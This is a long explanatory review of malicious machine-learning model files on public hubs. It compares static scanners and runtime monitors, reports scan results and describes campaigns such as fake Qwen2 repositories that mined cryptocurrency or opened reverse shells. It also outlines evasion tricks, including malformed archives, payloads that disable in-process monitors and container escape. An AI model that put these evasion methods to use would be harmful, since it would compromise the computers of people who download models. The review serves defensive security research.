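The same check could help with ModelShield. Its developers have thousands of benign traces, so they could count how often Python searches its folders twice before anyone investigates such an alarm. A pattern that passes the check may still become less accurate over time. When Saul and colleagues applied the rules they had kept to programs from later months, the rules flagged 1.6% of the benign ones.

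### Should a monitor run inside the framework?

ModelShield's wrappers are inside the framework, where Digregorio and colleagues consider monitoring unreliable. Neither group discusses the other's system, but their designs reflect a disagreement on this point.

According to NVD's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025), a flaw in Keras lets a model file make the library turn off its own safe mode. The file's description of the model's architecture can call the Keras function that disables the protection, and a Lambda layer later in the same file can then run any Python code.

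In their earlier study, Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in Keras and Skops, a library for storing scikit-learn models. All six let a model file run code while loading, although the developers of both libraries had presented their formats as secure.

Python's developers are similarly cautious about monitoring from within Python. *PEP 578* introduced audit hooks, which notify a monitoring program of events inside Python, and warned that this was "not sandboxing". A hacking contest later included a challenge built around the hooks, which led people to report several weaknesses to Python's security team. The Python developer vstinner (2021) replied that the design explicitly ruled out using the hooks to build a sandbox.

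ModelShield uses eBPF to record system calls in the kernel, so it still records them when its wrappers fail. But if a payload disables a wrapper, ModelShield takes the label from one of its other sources, and that label may be wrong.

A wrong label can still affect the verdict, because ModelShield looks for patterns in each phase separately. The wrapper writes labels from the same process that runs the payload, so the payload may be able to interfere with them. Ali and Case assume that the attacker does not have administrator-level access, which could be used to tamper with the framework or ModelShield. But the Keras flaw shows that a model file may be able to change a framework's behaviour without such access.

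RE-MOAT also depends partly on the process it monitors. The program that loads the model sends the signals that start and stop RE-MOAT's recording, and a payload runs inside that same program.

Researchers can detect the loading phase from the kernel alone. In *Context-Aware eBPF-Based Blocking of Deserialization Attacks for AI Model Supply Chain Security*, Lee, Kim and colleagues treat a process as loading from when it opens a `.pt` model file until it closes the file. During that time, the kernel stops the process from starting programs, connecting to other computers or opening files for writing.

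Lee and colleagues made six malicious files to test this, and the kernel blocked the payload in all six. The test included no benign models, so it provides no false-positive rate. The ban on writing files could stop some harmless older models from loading, because PyTorch unpacks them into a temporary folder as it loads them. The method also misses payloads that wait until the file is closed, which the team plans to address.

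### When it matters who made the call

Digregorio and colleagues do not try to separate the model's actions from the framework's. ModelShield's labels don't separate them either, so the two systems differ less on this point than their descriptions suggest. The main difference is that RE-MOAT lists what a model may do, while ModelShield lists what attacks do.

Tracing actions more finely can be very valuable in other software. *GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025) monitors programs written in Go, which combine code from many outside packages in one file. At each system call, it examines the call stack, the chain of functions that led to the call. It skips Go's standard functions and attributes the call to the nearest outside package. Each package has its own list of permitted actions.

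The researchers inserted five kinds of malicious behaviour into packages used by five large projects. GoLeash identified the malicious package in 98% of cases, while rules for the whole program succeeded in only 32%. A large program may legitimately open connections and start other programs, so rules for the whole program have to allow these actions, and a malicious package can then perform them unnoticed.

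A framework loading a model has little reason to do anything dangerous. RE-MOAT's boundary for loading PyTorch models forbids all network connections and new processes, so the analyst can treat either one as suspicious without knowing whether the model or the framework caused it. This is a good reason to leave attribution out, but it is weaker for actions that frameworks also perform, such as reading `/proc/cpuinfo`, where knowing the source would help.

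GoLeash's method would be hard to apply to these cases. A pickle can call functions that are already in Python or the framework, so the call stack may contain no outside package to attribute the action to. The stack could still be useful if it showed an unusual sequence of calls, such as the pickle loader calling a function that starts programs. Cesarano and colleagues check the whole sequence for a similar reason, since a malicious package can perform an action by calling a trusted one.

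### Keeping the patterns up to date

ModelShield's patterns are a denylist of harmful behaviour rather than forbidden functions. The system had 193 patterns when Ali and Case presented it in *The Model Is the Malware* at the DEF CON 34 security conference, and the later description has 195.

Behaviour probably changes more slowly than the functions that produce it. Lee and colleagues made six test files in three pairs, and the two files in each pair used different Python functions to achieve the same effect. A static scanner caught only one file in each pair, but the kernel could block both at the same type of system call. A list of behaviours can therefore be shorter than a list of dangerous functions.

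Some patterns will still go out of date. Many of the theft patterns depend on where programs keep the files that hold passwords, cloud keys or cryptocurrency wallets, and developers can move these files or introduce new ones.

A gap in RE-MOAT's list causes false alarms, which an analyst will notice, but a missing pattern in ModelShield lets a malicious model pass without warning. ModelShield passed the model that ran `touch`, and Ali and Case found out only because they had GPT-5.5 check the model's trace. A boundary like RE-MOAT's for PyTorch would have flagged the same action without a new entry.

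## How do scanners judge a model without running it?

Designers of static scanners also choose between a denylist and an allowlist, but they apply the list to the functions that a model file refers to instead of to the model's behaviour. A scanner can read the function names without a sandbox, so it is fast enough for a hub to run on every upload. Cisco says its open-source antivirus program, ClamAV, can check a pickle in milliseconds. By comparison, ModelShield typically needs about 12 seconds per model.

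### Checking names against a denylist

PickleScan, a free scanner for pickle files, is a simple example. A scanner of this kind works in three steps:

1. Find the pickle, unpacking a ZIP archive if necessary.
2. Read the opcodes without executing them, and list every function or class that the file would import.
3. Compare the names with a denylist and report any matches.

The second step is harder when a pickle uses the STACK_GLOBAL opcode, as newer pickles often do. The GLOBAL opcode has the function's name written beside it, but STACK_GLOBAL takes the name from the stack, so the scanner has to work out what text would be there at that point.

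Hugging Face's own pickle scan displays the imported names beside each file and highlights suspicious ones. In its documentation, Hugging Face warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof". Its staff maintain the lists of safe and unsafe names as best they can, but do not audit Python packages for dangerous functions.

ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, scans pickles and also checks Keras files for Lambda layers and TensorFlow SavedModels for risky operations. ModelAudit is a similar scanner. In 2024, Protect AI reported running ModelScan on more than 400,000 artifacts from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's own scan of model code handled only pickles at the time, and Protect AI concluded that the hub's checks could give users a false sense of security. The company had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Casey and colleagues found similar gaps that year.

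### Why lists of names fail in both directions

A function can be harmless or harmful depending on its arguments. Python's `open` function can open a language model's vocabulary file or the user's private key. A denylist that includes `open` will cause false alarms, and one that leaves it out will miss some thefts. Ali and Case therefore argue that adding more functions to the lists would not solve the problem.

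Many functions also have the same effect. Python includes several ways to start a program, and the packages that models depend on add more, sometimes inside functions whose names sound harmless. Nobody can list them all, and a new version of any package may add another.

Kellas and colleagues examined the nine malicious models that ModelScan missed in their tests. Five used functions that were not on its denylist. Three loaded further instructions from elsewhere while running, so the scanner never examined those instructions.

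The ninth contained a pickle with more than one STOP opcode. ModelScan stopped reading at the first, before it reached the payload. The pickle machine would stop there too, so loading the file normally would not run the payload. Another malicious file would have to load the rest. Whether this counts as a miss depends on whether a scanner should report hidden code that doesn't run when the file is loaded normally.

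A scanner also has to open the file before it can read any names. Frameworks accept models in many archive and compression formats, sometimes nested, and a scanner may not support them all. Ali and Case also describe malformed files that a scanner fails to parse but the framework still loads. If a hub treated a failed scan as a pass, such a file would look safe. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file with no "ok" or "infected" badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing badge doesn't mean the file is clean.

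Some attackers use parts of a file that the framework ignores. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories in November 2026. The scan found five malicious models, all in GGUF, a format that Zhao and colleagues had rated secure. Two contained a Windows program after the last block of weights. Model loaders don't read that region, so something else would have to extract and start the program. The secure rating may still hold for loading, but a scanner that skipped GGUF files because of it would miss the program.

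### Working out what the hidden code does

To go beyond checking names, Zhao and colleagues built MalHug, a system that analyses the code itself. They ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It covered 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, totalling 179.4 terabytes.

The MalHug study included datasets because some come with a Python script that prepares the data. At the time, Hugging Face's standard command for loading a dataset ran this script by default, so an attacker didn't need a model. The study found such scripts in 6,578 datasets, or 3.7%.

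MalHug analyses a file in three stages:

1. **Extract the code.** It lists a pickle's opcodes and looks for any that can import or call a function. If it finds one, Fickling, a tool described below, translates the pickle into something close to ordinary Python. MalHug then collects the text passed to each suspicious function, since this text may be a whole program. For a Keras Lambda layer, it converts the compiled Python back into source code. Dataset scripts are already readable.
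2. **Follow the data.** Taint analysis traces whether data from a sensitive source can reach a function that could misuse it, called a sink. A program might read the computer's settings, which often include passwords, and separately download some weights. That is usually harmless. If the settings become part of what the program sends, MalHug reports a possible theft.
3. **Match patterns.** Taint analysis needs Python functions to follow, but a payload may consist of a shell command stored as text. MalHug searches for these with YARA, a program that compares files with patterns written by malware analysts.

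The researchers then reviewed the results by hand and found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. Of the models, 76 used pickle or one of its variants and 15 used Keras Lambda layers.

MalHug's first filter shows how many false alarms a careless denylist could cause. The most common match was `getattr`, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function indirectly, and Hugging Face labelled it unsafe. `getattr` accounted for 91% of the matches in the published counts, with 3,775 in models and 456 in dataset scripts. Zhao and colleagues checked the arguments passed to it and found no malicious use.

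Without `getattr`, those counts include only 78 matches in pickles, close to the 76 malicious pickle models. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one model can contain several matches, but they suggest that a short, well-chosen denylist would have found most of the same pickles. The deeper analysis probably helped more with Keras, where the filter found 72 Lambda layers but only 15 models were malicious.

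MalHug only flagged risky operations in TensorFlow models. Zhao and colleagues reasoned that these operations could not directly inject system commands. That reasoning now looks too optimistic, because Ali and Case list code execution and shell access among the effects of later TensorFlow attacks.

MalHug's recall cannot be calculated from the 91 models, because the researchers had no large collection of correctly labelled models to test it on. They used Fickling and ModelScan for the first filter, so any payload those tools missed would never have reached the taint analysis. They found no models with code disguised to defeat static analysis, but those are the models their method was most likely to miss.

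### Permitting only trusted functions

Trail of Bits, the security company that makes Fickling, took a different approach. It argues in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that a complete denylist would have to cover nearly every Python library. To show the problem, its developers uploaded a test pickle with a dangerous import to Hugging Face, and the hub's scanners did not flag it.

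Fickling's newer scanner uses an allowlist. The developers permit an import only if it cannot:

- run code, or cause other code to run;
- read or change parts of an object;
- import other Python objects or find ones already in memory;
- load another serialized file.

These rules are so strict that `getattr` breaks the second one, even though every use Zhao and colleagues checked was harmless. The developers accept such false alarms because they don't want to judge each use by its arguments.

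Fickling's allowlist is based on the imports in 3,000 pickle files from popular Hugging Face repositories. Most of the files used the same few imports, so the list could be short. With this list, Fickling caught every file in a set with injected payloads and passed 99% of the clean files.

Catching every payload is expected, since a payload normally has to import something that isn't on the allowlist. The 99% is more informative, but it may be too high for the whole hub, because the allowlist came from popular models and obscure ones are more likely to use unusual libraries. Zhao and colleagues counted 335,893 models in PyTorch formats in 2024, and false alarms on even 1% of them would mean about 3,400 models for someone to check.

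### Enforcing the list while the model loads

A scanner and a framework read the same file with different software, so they may interpret it differently. A restricted loader avoids this problem by checking each import when the pickle machine reaches it. An unusual archive doesn't help the attacker, because the loader has already opened it by the time it checks the imports. Fickling can also work this way if a developer adds one line at the start of a program, which makes Python's pickle loader refuse any import outside Fickling's allowlist.

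PyTorch's `weights_only` setting works on the same principle, with one default allowlist for every model. Users can add functions to the list, but they must decide which are safe. Kellas and colleagues found that only 36 different functions and classes blocked models in the 219 repositories that could not use the setting. Many came from well-known libraries such as NumPy. PyTorch's developers could presumably let many of these models load by making the default list slightly longer, though every addition would also give attackers another function to try.

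Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to write a separate list for each library. Before any model arrives, it analyses the library's source code to work out which functions a genuine model needs. They illustrate this with a small library that has two classes. `Model` contains a `Tensor`, which holds the weights, and `Tensor` has a `__reduce__` method that names a function for reading weights from a file. PickleBall would analyse it as follows:

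1. Put `Model` in a queue of classes to examine.
2. `Model` has no `__reduce__` method, so permit the pickle to import it. Add its subclasses and the classes of its attributes to the queue. This adds `Tensor`.
3. `Tensor` has a `__reduce__` method, so permit the pickle to import and call the function that the method names. Add the types of that function's arguments to the queue.
4. Continue until the queue is empty.

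The result is two lists, one of permitted imports and one of permitted calls. A pickle may be allowed to create an object from an imported class but not to call that class as a function. For the 16 libraries in the study, PickleBall permitted between 767 and 1,816 imports but only 61 to 64 calls. The list of calls matters more for security because a typical payload needs to call a function. If a file tries to call a function that runs shell commands, PickleBall blocks the call because loading a genuine model does not require that function.

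The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library and needs repeating only when the library changes. Enforcing the lists added less than a millisecond to a typical load. But the researchers first had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand, because their analysis software could not handle some of Python's features.

PickleBall can also leave out functions that a genuine model uses. Python programs can attach new data to an object after creating it, and the library's source code may not show what kind. PickleBall therefore replaces a forbidden import with an empty stand-in and raises an error only if something tries to use it. Twelve models from the text-analysis library flair contained unexpected training records, but they still worked because making predictions doesn't require those records.

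PickleBall blocked about a fifth of the benign models in its own tests, most of them from the YOLO family of image-recognition models. Some YOLO files refer to the same function by different names, and PickleBall had permitted only one.

An attacker might also be able to do harm by combining permitted calls, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack. PickleBall would not detect one, because it checks which functions a pickle calls, not what those calls do to the computer.

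PickleBall and `weights_only` therefore combine features of static and dynamic analysis. Like static scanners, they use lists prepared before the model arrives, but they apply those lists while the pickle is running. They block a forbidden call instead of recording its effects, so they can protect an ordinary user without a sandbox. Neither covers payloads in other formats or code that runs later for reasons unrelated to the pickle.

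| Tool | What it examines | How it decides | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Pickles | Denylist of functions | Before loading |
| ModelScan | Pickles, Keras files, SavedModels | Denylist of functions, layers and operations | Before loading |
| MalHug | The same formats, and dataset scripts | Data flow and patterns in extracted code | Before loading |
| Fickling | Pickles | Allowlist based on popular models | Before or during loading |
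| `weights_only` | PyTorch pickles | One default allowlist | During loading |
| PickleBall | Pickles | Allowlists derived from each library's source code | During loading |

### What Hugging Face runs on uploads

Hugging Face now combines several scanners. It runs ClamAV on every file each time someone changes a repository. The hub's older documentation says that ClamAV does not detect pickle exploits, but Cisco added this ability in August 2025. Hugging Face also runs its pickle import scan and, as Siddiq and colleagues note, TruffleHog, which looks for passwords and keys that authors uploaded by accident.

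Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* pages describe two additional commercial scanners. Protect AI's Guardian looks for pickle, Keras and other exploits, and its developers use reports from people rewarded for finding vulnerabilities. JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds in a model before flagging the model as malicious, to reduce false positives. JFrog, which sells the scanner, says this removes 96% of the false positives from the hub's other scanners.

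Scanners can give different results for the same file. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* explains that Hugging Face may label a model dangerous when JFrog does not, and vice versa. A user who sees one warning among several clean results has to decide which company's result to trust.

In October 2025, Hugging Face added results from VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many antivirus programs. According to *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid, 2025), written on Hugging Face's behalf, the hub looks up each file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. This can quickly identify a known malicious file, but a new file has no record, and changing even one byte normally produces a different hash.

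More scanners also don't always provide more independent checks. VirusTotal (2025) announced that it was adding PickleScan and ModelScan to its tools. If both lack a rule for some function, running them in two places won't help detect a model that uses it.

### Waiting for a new rule

CVE-2025-1550, a flaw in Keras, let an attacker run code through the JSON description of a model's architecture, even in safe mode. The file needed no pickled code or Lambda layer, so scanners that looked for those would find no match.

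After the flaw became public in early 2025, Hugging Face began using new rules from Protect AI that listed it by number. Digregorio and colleagues report that other scanners on the hub still failed to flag examples of it weeks later. A user could have seen one warning and several apparently clean results for the same dangerous file.

Some of this delay is avoidable, since a company can write a rule soon after an announcement. But the scanners' developers could not have written a rule for this trick before they knew about it. Protect AI has also added checks over time. Its *4M Models Scanned* lists four detection modules that the company added after its partnership with the hub began in October 2024. Models uploaded before then had passed without those checks.

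### Code that is outside the model file

Most of these scanners focus on model artifacts, but some repositories also contain Python code that runs when a user loads the model. Siddiq and colleagues counted these repositories by looking for a tag that marks custom code or for file names that the loading software recognises.

| Hub | Repositories with custom code | All repositories | Share with custom code |
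|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 2,107,935 | 1.7% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 192,556 | 3.2% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 68,736 | 4.6% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% |

These counts are approximate and may include some repositories that load without custom code, because one of the file names, `__init__.py`, is common in Python projects. The percentages for the three large hubs are small, but they represent about 46,000 repositories. On Hugging Face, 64% of the repositories with custom code were for generating text, where developers often invent new architectures.

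Only some of the Python in a repository runs during loading. Siddiq and colleagues started from the files that the loading software opens first and traced which other code those files could call. This reduced 128,487 Python files to 67,009. The true number may be somewhat higher, because Python imports can depend on what happens while the code runs.

They then ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on the repositories. None of the four reported anything in the code that could run during loading. These tools mainly examine model artifacts, so a clean result is only weak evidence that the Python files in the same repository are safe.

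Tools for ordinary source code produced many alerts, but few pointed to an attack. Bandit, which looks for insecure Python, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. About 78% of its alerts were for `assert`, a statement programmers use to check their assumptions. CodeQL, which follows data through a program, flagged 5.2%, and 98% of its alerts concerned one subtle weakness in how programs compare secrets. YARA matched 7.0%, but 83% of its matches came from a rule for recognising a 3D graphics format. Siddiq and colleagues found no clear evidence of malware in these results.

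Most of these tools look for careless security mistakes, so they can miss malicious code such as a reverse shell, which may contain none. MalHug's taint analysis would suit custom model code better, because that code is ordinary Python, like the dataset scripts MalHug already analysed.

The hubs do little else to control this code. Siddiq and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, only Hugging Face documented automated scanning. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed each contribution themselves, which is practical with 16 repositories but not with two million. None of the five hubs fully isolated custom code while it ran.

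Attackers have noticed this gap. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes 13 malicious repositories that JFrog found in November 2026. Their Python files were written to steal passwords and keys from anyone who loaded the repositories with `trust_remote_code` turned on. One repository contained no weights at all, and Hugging Face displayed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled them all the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

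Leaving `trust_remote_code` off should prevent this kind of attack. But flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio generators, let some repositories run code anyway until a fix in May 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026).

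## How many malicious models have large scans found, and what do they do?

Large scans of Hugging Face have found between about 1 and 11 malicious models for every 10,000 examined. Most of those whose names are public look like researchers' tests of the hub's scanners, and only a few look like attempts to steal data or take over a computer. But criminals do use the hub, and in autumn 2026 one operation earned about $5,000 from fake models that mined cryptocurrency.

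### Two dynamic scans in 2026

Digregorio and colleagues listed the Hugging Face repositories that matched the keywords "pytorch" or "keras" and were last updated in 2025. From these 40,162 repositories, they took only files with extensions that PyTorch and Keras commonly use, then dropped those that needed extra software, which left 77,974 artifacts. RE-MOAT flagged 23 of them while they loaded, and the researchers confirmed by manual inspection that all 23 were malicious. Some ran operating-system commands and others opened reverse shells.

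Ali and Case ran ModelShield on newer models, uploaded from 25 March to 5 May 2026. They scanned 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope (a Chinese hub) and 10,000 from Kaggle (a data-science site that also hosts models). They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face.

Finding no malicious models on Kaggle is only weak evidence that it differs from Hugging Face. At Hugging Face's rate, 10,000 models would include about four malicious ones, and one or two people might have uploaded them all, since about 20 accounts uploaded the 41 found on Hugging Face. Finding none on ModelScope is better evidence of a real difference, because the same rate would give about 12 malicious models from five or six accounts. Ali and Case describe Hugging Face as the hub that both attackers and researchers target most.

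ModelShield kept running on Hugging Face until 19 August, and reportedly scanned 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones. It is unclear whether the 224,164 includes the first 105,000 models scanned. If it does, the later scanning found 8.8 malicious models per 10,000 instead of 4.7.

Counting by day avoids this problem. ModelShield found 41 malicious models in the first 42 days and 105 in the next 106 days, or about one a day in both periods. Hugging Face grew by roughly 3,000 repositories a day between late 2025 and November 2026. ModelShield was scanning 2,500 a day in the first period, so it probably covered most of the new uploads.

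### Finds per 10,000

| Scan | Examined | Malicious | Per 10,000 | Which models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues (ModelTracer) | 12,973 models | 14 | 10.8 | Unknown selection |
| Zhao and colleagues (MalHug) | 705,991 models | 91 | 1.3 | Most of the hub in 2024 |
| Digregorio and colleagues (RE-MOAT) | 77,974 artifacts | 23 | 2.9 | PyTorch and Keras files from repositories last updated in 2025 |
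| Ali and Case (ModelShield), to 5 May 2026 | 105,000 models | 41 | 3.9 | New uploads |
| Ali and Case (ModelShield), to 19 August 2026 | 224,164 models | 105 | 4.7 | New uploads, perhaps including the first scan |

The researchers chose and counted models too differently for their rates to be comparable. The highest rate is eight times the lowest, but this doesn't show that the hub became safer or more dangerous.

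MalHug's rate is low largely because its denominator includes models in formats that can't run code. Dividing MalHug's 76 malicious pickle models by the hub's 335,893 models in PyTorch formats gives 2.3 per 10,000, much closer to RE-MOAT's rate. This is only a rough correction, because other frameworks use pickle too.

RE-MOAT gives its rate per file, and its repositories held an average of 2.2 artifacts each. If the 23 malicious files all came from different repositories, about 5.7 in every 10,000 repositories contained one, so counting repositories instead of files could almost double the rate.

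The age of the models also matters, because Hugging Face and the uploaders remove some malicious models. ModelShield caught its 41 between six hours and 23 days after upload. By September 2026, 12 of them were gone. If Ali and Case had waited until then to scan, they could have found only 29, or 2.8 per 10,000, about RE-MOAT's rate for older repositories. But one account had uploaded nine of the 12, so the share that disappears could easily differ in another year.

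The studies also define "malicious" differently. Neither Digregorio and colleagues nor Ali and Case count a payload that only prints a message, but Ali and Case do count one that ran a program to create an empty file. Zhao and colleagues judged code without running it, so they could count a payload that would have failed.

The scans' size limits probably matter less, because a payload needs no weights and an attacker has little reason to upload a huge file. Chance alone could explain the gap between 2.9 and 3.9, but it could not easily explain Casey and colleagues' 10.8. Explaining that figure would require knowing where their models came from.

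A scan's rate can also be very low because it looks for something rare. The November 2026 scan found five malicious GGUF models, or about 0.015 per 10,000 repositories. Together they had 2,428 downloads, according to the Russian-language news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026).

### How many malicious models did the scans miss?

Digregorio and colleagues inspected only the artifacts that RE-MOAT flagged on the hub, so nobody knows how many malicious artifacts it missed there. Ali and Case partly checked what ModelShield missed by running four static scanners (ModelScan, PickleScan, Fickling and ModelAudit) on a subset of 10,000 models. The scanners together flagged 565 models. The researchers inspected these by hand and found only eight malicious models, five of which ModelShield had caught.

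Two of the three models that ModelShield missed crashed the framework before their payloads could run. The third read a sensitive file but did nothing harmful afterwards, so it didn't fully match any of ModelShield's patterns.

Five out of eight is a recall of 62.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 91%. The check is good evidence that ModelShield misses some malicious models, but eight models are too few to tell whether it misses a tenth of them or three quarters.

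Three misses in 10,000 models would mean about 30 in the full 105,000, with a 95% range from about 6 to 90. This assumes the 10,000 models resembled the rest, but Ali and Case don't say how they chose them. Their check with GPT-5.5 suggested only nine or ten misses. Part of the gap may arise because GPT-5.5 read traces, and a model that crashes early leaves no payload activity in its trace.

Every tool could also have missed some malicious models in the subset. But Fickling and ModelAudit together flagged all 41 malicious models from the main scan, so the pooled static warnings probably include nearly everything that ModelShield can detect. The warnings are weaker evidence about payloads that evade both static scanning and ModelShield, such as one that uses an unfamiliar function and waits for a particular input.

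It is debatable whether the two models that crashed should count as misses. They might run on another version of the framework, but they might also never harm anyone.

### What the 41 models do

The table sorts the 41 models by format, by the class of behaviour ModelShield assigned, and by the phase in which it recorded that behaviour. A model can belong to more than one class.

| Format | Models | Code execution | Remote control | Other classes | Loading | Execution |
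|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | 19 | 9 | 7 | 4 system manipulation | 12 | 7 |
| PyTorch | 9 | 9 | 4 | 1 data theft, 1 privilege escalation | 5 | 4 |
| Joblib | 7 | 6 | 2 | None | 4 | 3 |
| NumPy | 4 | 4 | 1 | None | 1 | 3 |
| Dill | 1 | 1 | 0 | None | 0 | 1 |
| Scikit-learn | 1 | 1 | 0 | None | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 41 | 30 | 14 | 6 | 22 | 19 |

Code execution usually means the model started a command shell or another program. Starting a program is a typical first step in an attack, but it is also the easiest way to prove that a payload works.

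The "remote control" class includes any suspicious outbound connection, so its name often overstates what a model does. Seven of its 14 models matched no other class, and six of those seven have names that refer to ordinary Python tools for email, file transfer and other networking. Those six probably contacted a server without giving it control of anything. No model matched the patterns for ransomware, cryptocurrency mining or a lasting backdoor.

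A 2024 scan by JFrog flagged a different mix of models. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, about 20% of them opened a reverse shell, and 95% were PyTorch models. Only nine of ModelShield's 41 models were in PyTorch formats. The wider range of formats in 2026 may be because many uploaders were testing which formats the scanners could read.

### Would an ordinary user trigger them?

The 22 payloads in the loading phase run when the user opens the file. The 19 in the execution phase are harder to judge, because ModelShield also labelled a reverse shell as execution-phase when it had started during loading. In addition, 11 of the 19 are plain pickle, NumPy or dill files, and ModelShield has no separate inference step for those formats.

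Ali and Case explain that some of these files return a function instead of a model, and the payload runs when something calls the function. A PyTorch user could do this by accident, because PyTorch models are normally run by calling them like functions. But someone expecting a language model would probably open the file with a library that looks for weights and stops with an error if it finds none. A scikit-learn user would try to get a prediction from the model, which a bare function can't give. This seems a poor way to attack people, so the files may have been made to show that a scanner missed something. The names fit that explanation, since 17 of the 19 indicate a test or an exploit.

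The risk also depends on the user's software and settings. ModelShield ran PyTorch models in versions 2.4 and 1.13, both released before `weights_only` became the default. Someone who keeps the default in a current version would probably be safe from most of the nine PyTorch models. The four NumPy models affect only users who have explicitly allowed stored Python objects. For people who haven't changed any settings, the main danger is therefore plain pickle and joblib files, which account for 26 of the 41 models.

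### Researchers' tests and real attacks

Ali and Case list the 41 models in an appendix, and most of the names suggest that the models are tests. At least 35 of the names contain a phrase such as "bypass", "poc" (proof of concept), "rce" (remote code execution) or "modelscan-test". Four accounts uploaded 22 of the models, including one that uploaded nine, most of them named after the Python function they tried. Protect AI rewards people who find ways to hide code in model files, which gives researchers a good reason to upload such tests.

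If all 35 were tests, at most six of the 105,000 models were attacks, or about 0.6 per 10,000. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, and two of the 105 they found later, for a total of four out of 146, or less than 3%.

A name is weak evidence of whether any single model is an attack or a test. An attacker could add "poc" to a name to look harmless, and a researcher could choose a dull name for a test. The payload can be ambiguous too. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* describes two models that gave a computer at a fixed internet address remote access, as an attacker's model would. But Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs, the security company that found them, thought they looked more like a test of a new method.

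Few people seem to have downloaded the 41. When they were detected, 35 had no downloads and the other six had 424 in total. The most downloaded, with 192, was openly labelled a scanner-bypass test, so probably few of those downloads came from people who expected a useful model.

Hugging Face's scanners missed most of the 41 models. When ModelShield scanned them, Hugging Face had flagged six, and some of the files in a seventh. It was still hosting 29 of the 41 in September 2026.

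### Four models that look like real malware

The best-documented case is the reverse shell that Ali and Case traced across four processes. It was disguised as Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model was described as one that would need about 300 MB of weights, but the file was only 10.2 KB. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), an advisory, reports that the file was downloaded 108 times in three days, while the hub's scanners either reported no issue or still had it in a queue. The command was readable as plain text, but the attacker had packaged the file in a way that PyTorch could open and the scanners apparently could not.

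Whoever made the model revised the repository 12 times over two days, including five changes within 11 minutes, probably to get the payload working. The account's organisation had "Testing" in its name, so this could have been another test. Ali and Case reported the model to Hugging Face, which removed it within two days. They also reported the server to its host, Amazon, which took action.

The second model posed as a small set of weights for adapting a larger model. When it loaded, it collected the user's name, the list of accounts on the computer and the program's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. It then sent this data to outside servers. Hugging Face had already marked this one as unsafe, but it was still public on 5 May, as Ali (2026) notes in *Malicious ML Model Report*, and it was still there in September. It had no recorded downloads when ModelShield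 detected it.

The other two came from the longer scan. One posed as a version of MiniLM, a small language model, and started command shells as it loaded. ModelShield detected it within an hour of upload, when it had 126 downloads. Most of these probably came from automated programs, because few people would have found an unknown model so quickly. The second posed as Meta's Llama. It searched the user's command history for passwords, collected information about the computer and opened a reverse shell. ModelShield detected it after three hours, and Hugging Face disabled it after Ali and Case reported it.

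Security companies have found similar payloads. Rapid7 describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face that install remote-access trojans, programs that let an attacker operate the victim's computer from elsewhere.

### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

In October 2026, the company Pluto Security reported a larger campaign with 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts (summarised in Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*). The attackers disguised the repositories as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards, which can also mine some cryptocurrencies.

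If the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, a Python script in the repository ran before any model loaded, so the attack needed no software flaw. The most popular repository had no model. Its script removed other people's miners, installed its own, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions opened a reverse shell. A later one could break out of a container and take over the host, so a researcher who studied it in an ordinary container would have put the host at risk.

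The 31 repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, including 28,412 from the most popular one. Pluto warns that this isn't the number of infected servers. Download counts can also be misleading. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI model that gained over 200,000 downloads in a day, most likely through artificial inflation.

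Two other observations are better evidence that the miners reached real victims. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl, which is a modest amount by the standards of malware. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

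Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts behind the first wave, and within days another 19 repositories appeared. When Antipov wrote at the end of October, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular one but a copy was still available. Pluto suspects a Chinese-speaking attacker because of comments in the code, the location of the servers and the hours of activity, though it has not identified anyone.

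RE-MOAT would not have found this campaign, because it loads only model artifacts and the harmful code was in a separate script. Hugging Face's automatic checks missed it too. The fake OpenAI model also relied on a script, which installed password-stealing software on Windows.

Some malicious pages on the hub have no code to scan. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that attackers created at least 3,501 web pages and 201 model repositories there to lure people to malware on other sites. Some of the repositories were empty. A rate of malicious models per 10,000 doesn't count these pages and repositories, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous the hub is to visitors.

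### How widely developers use flagged models

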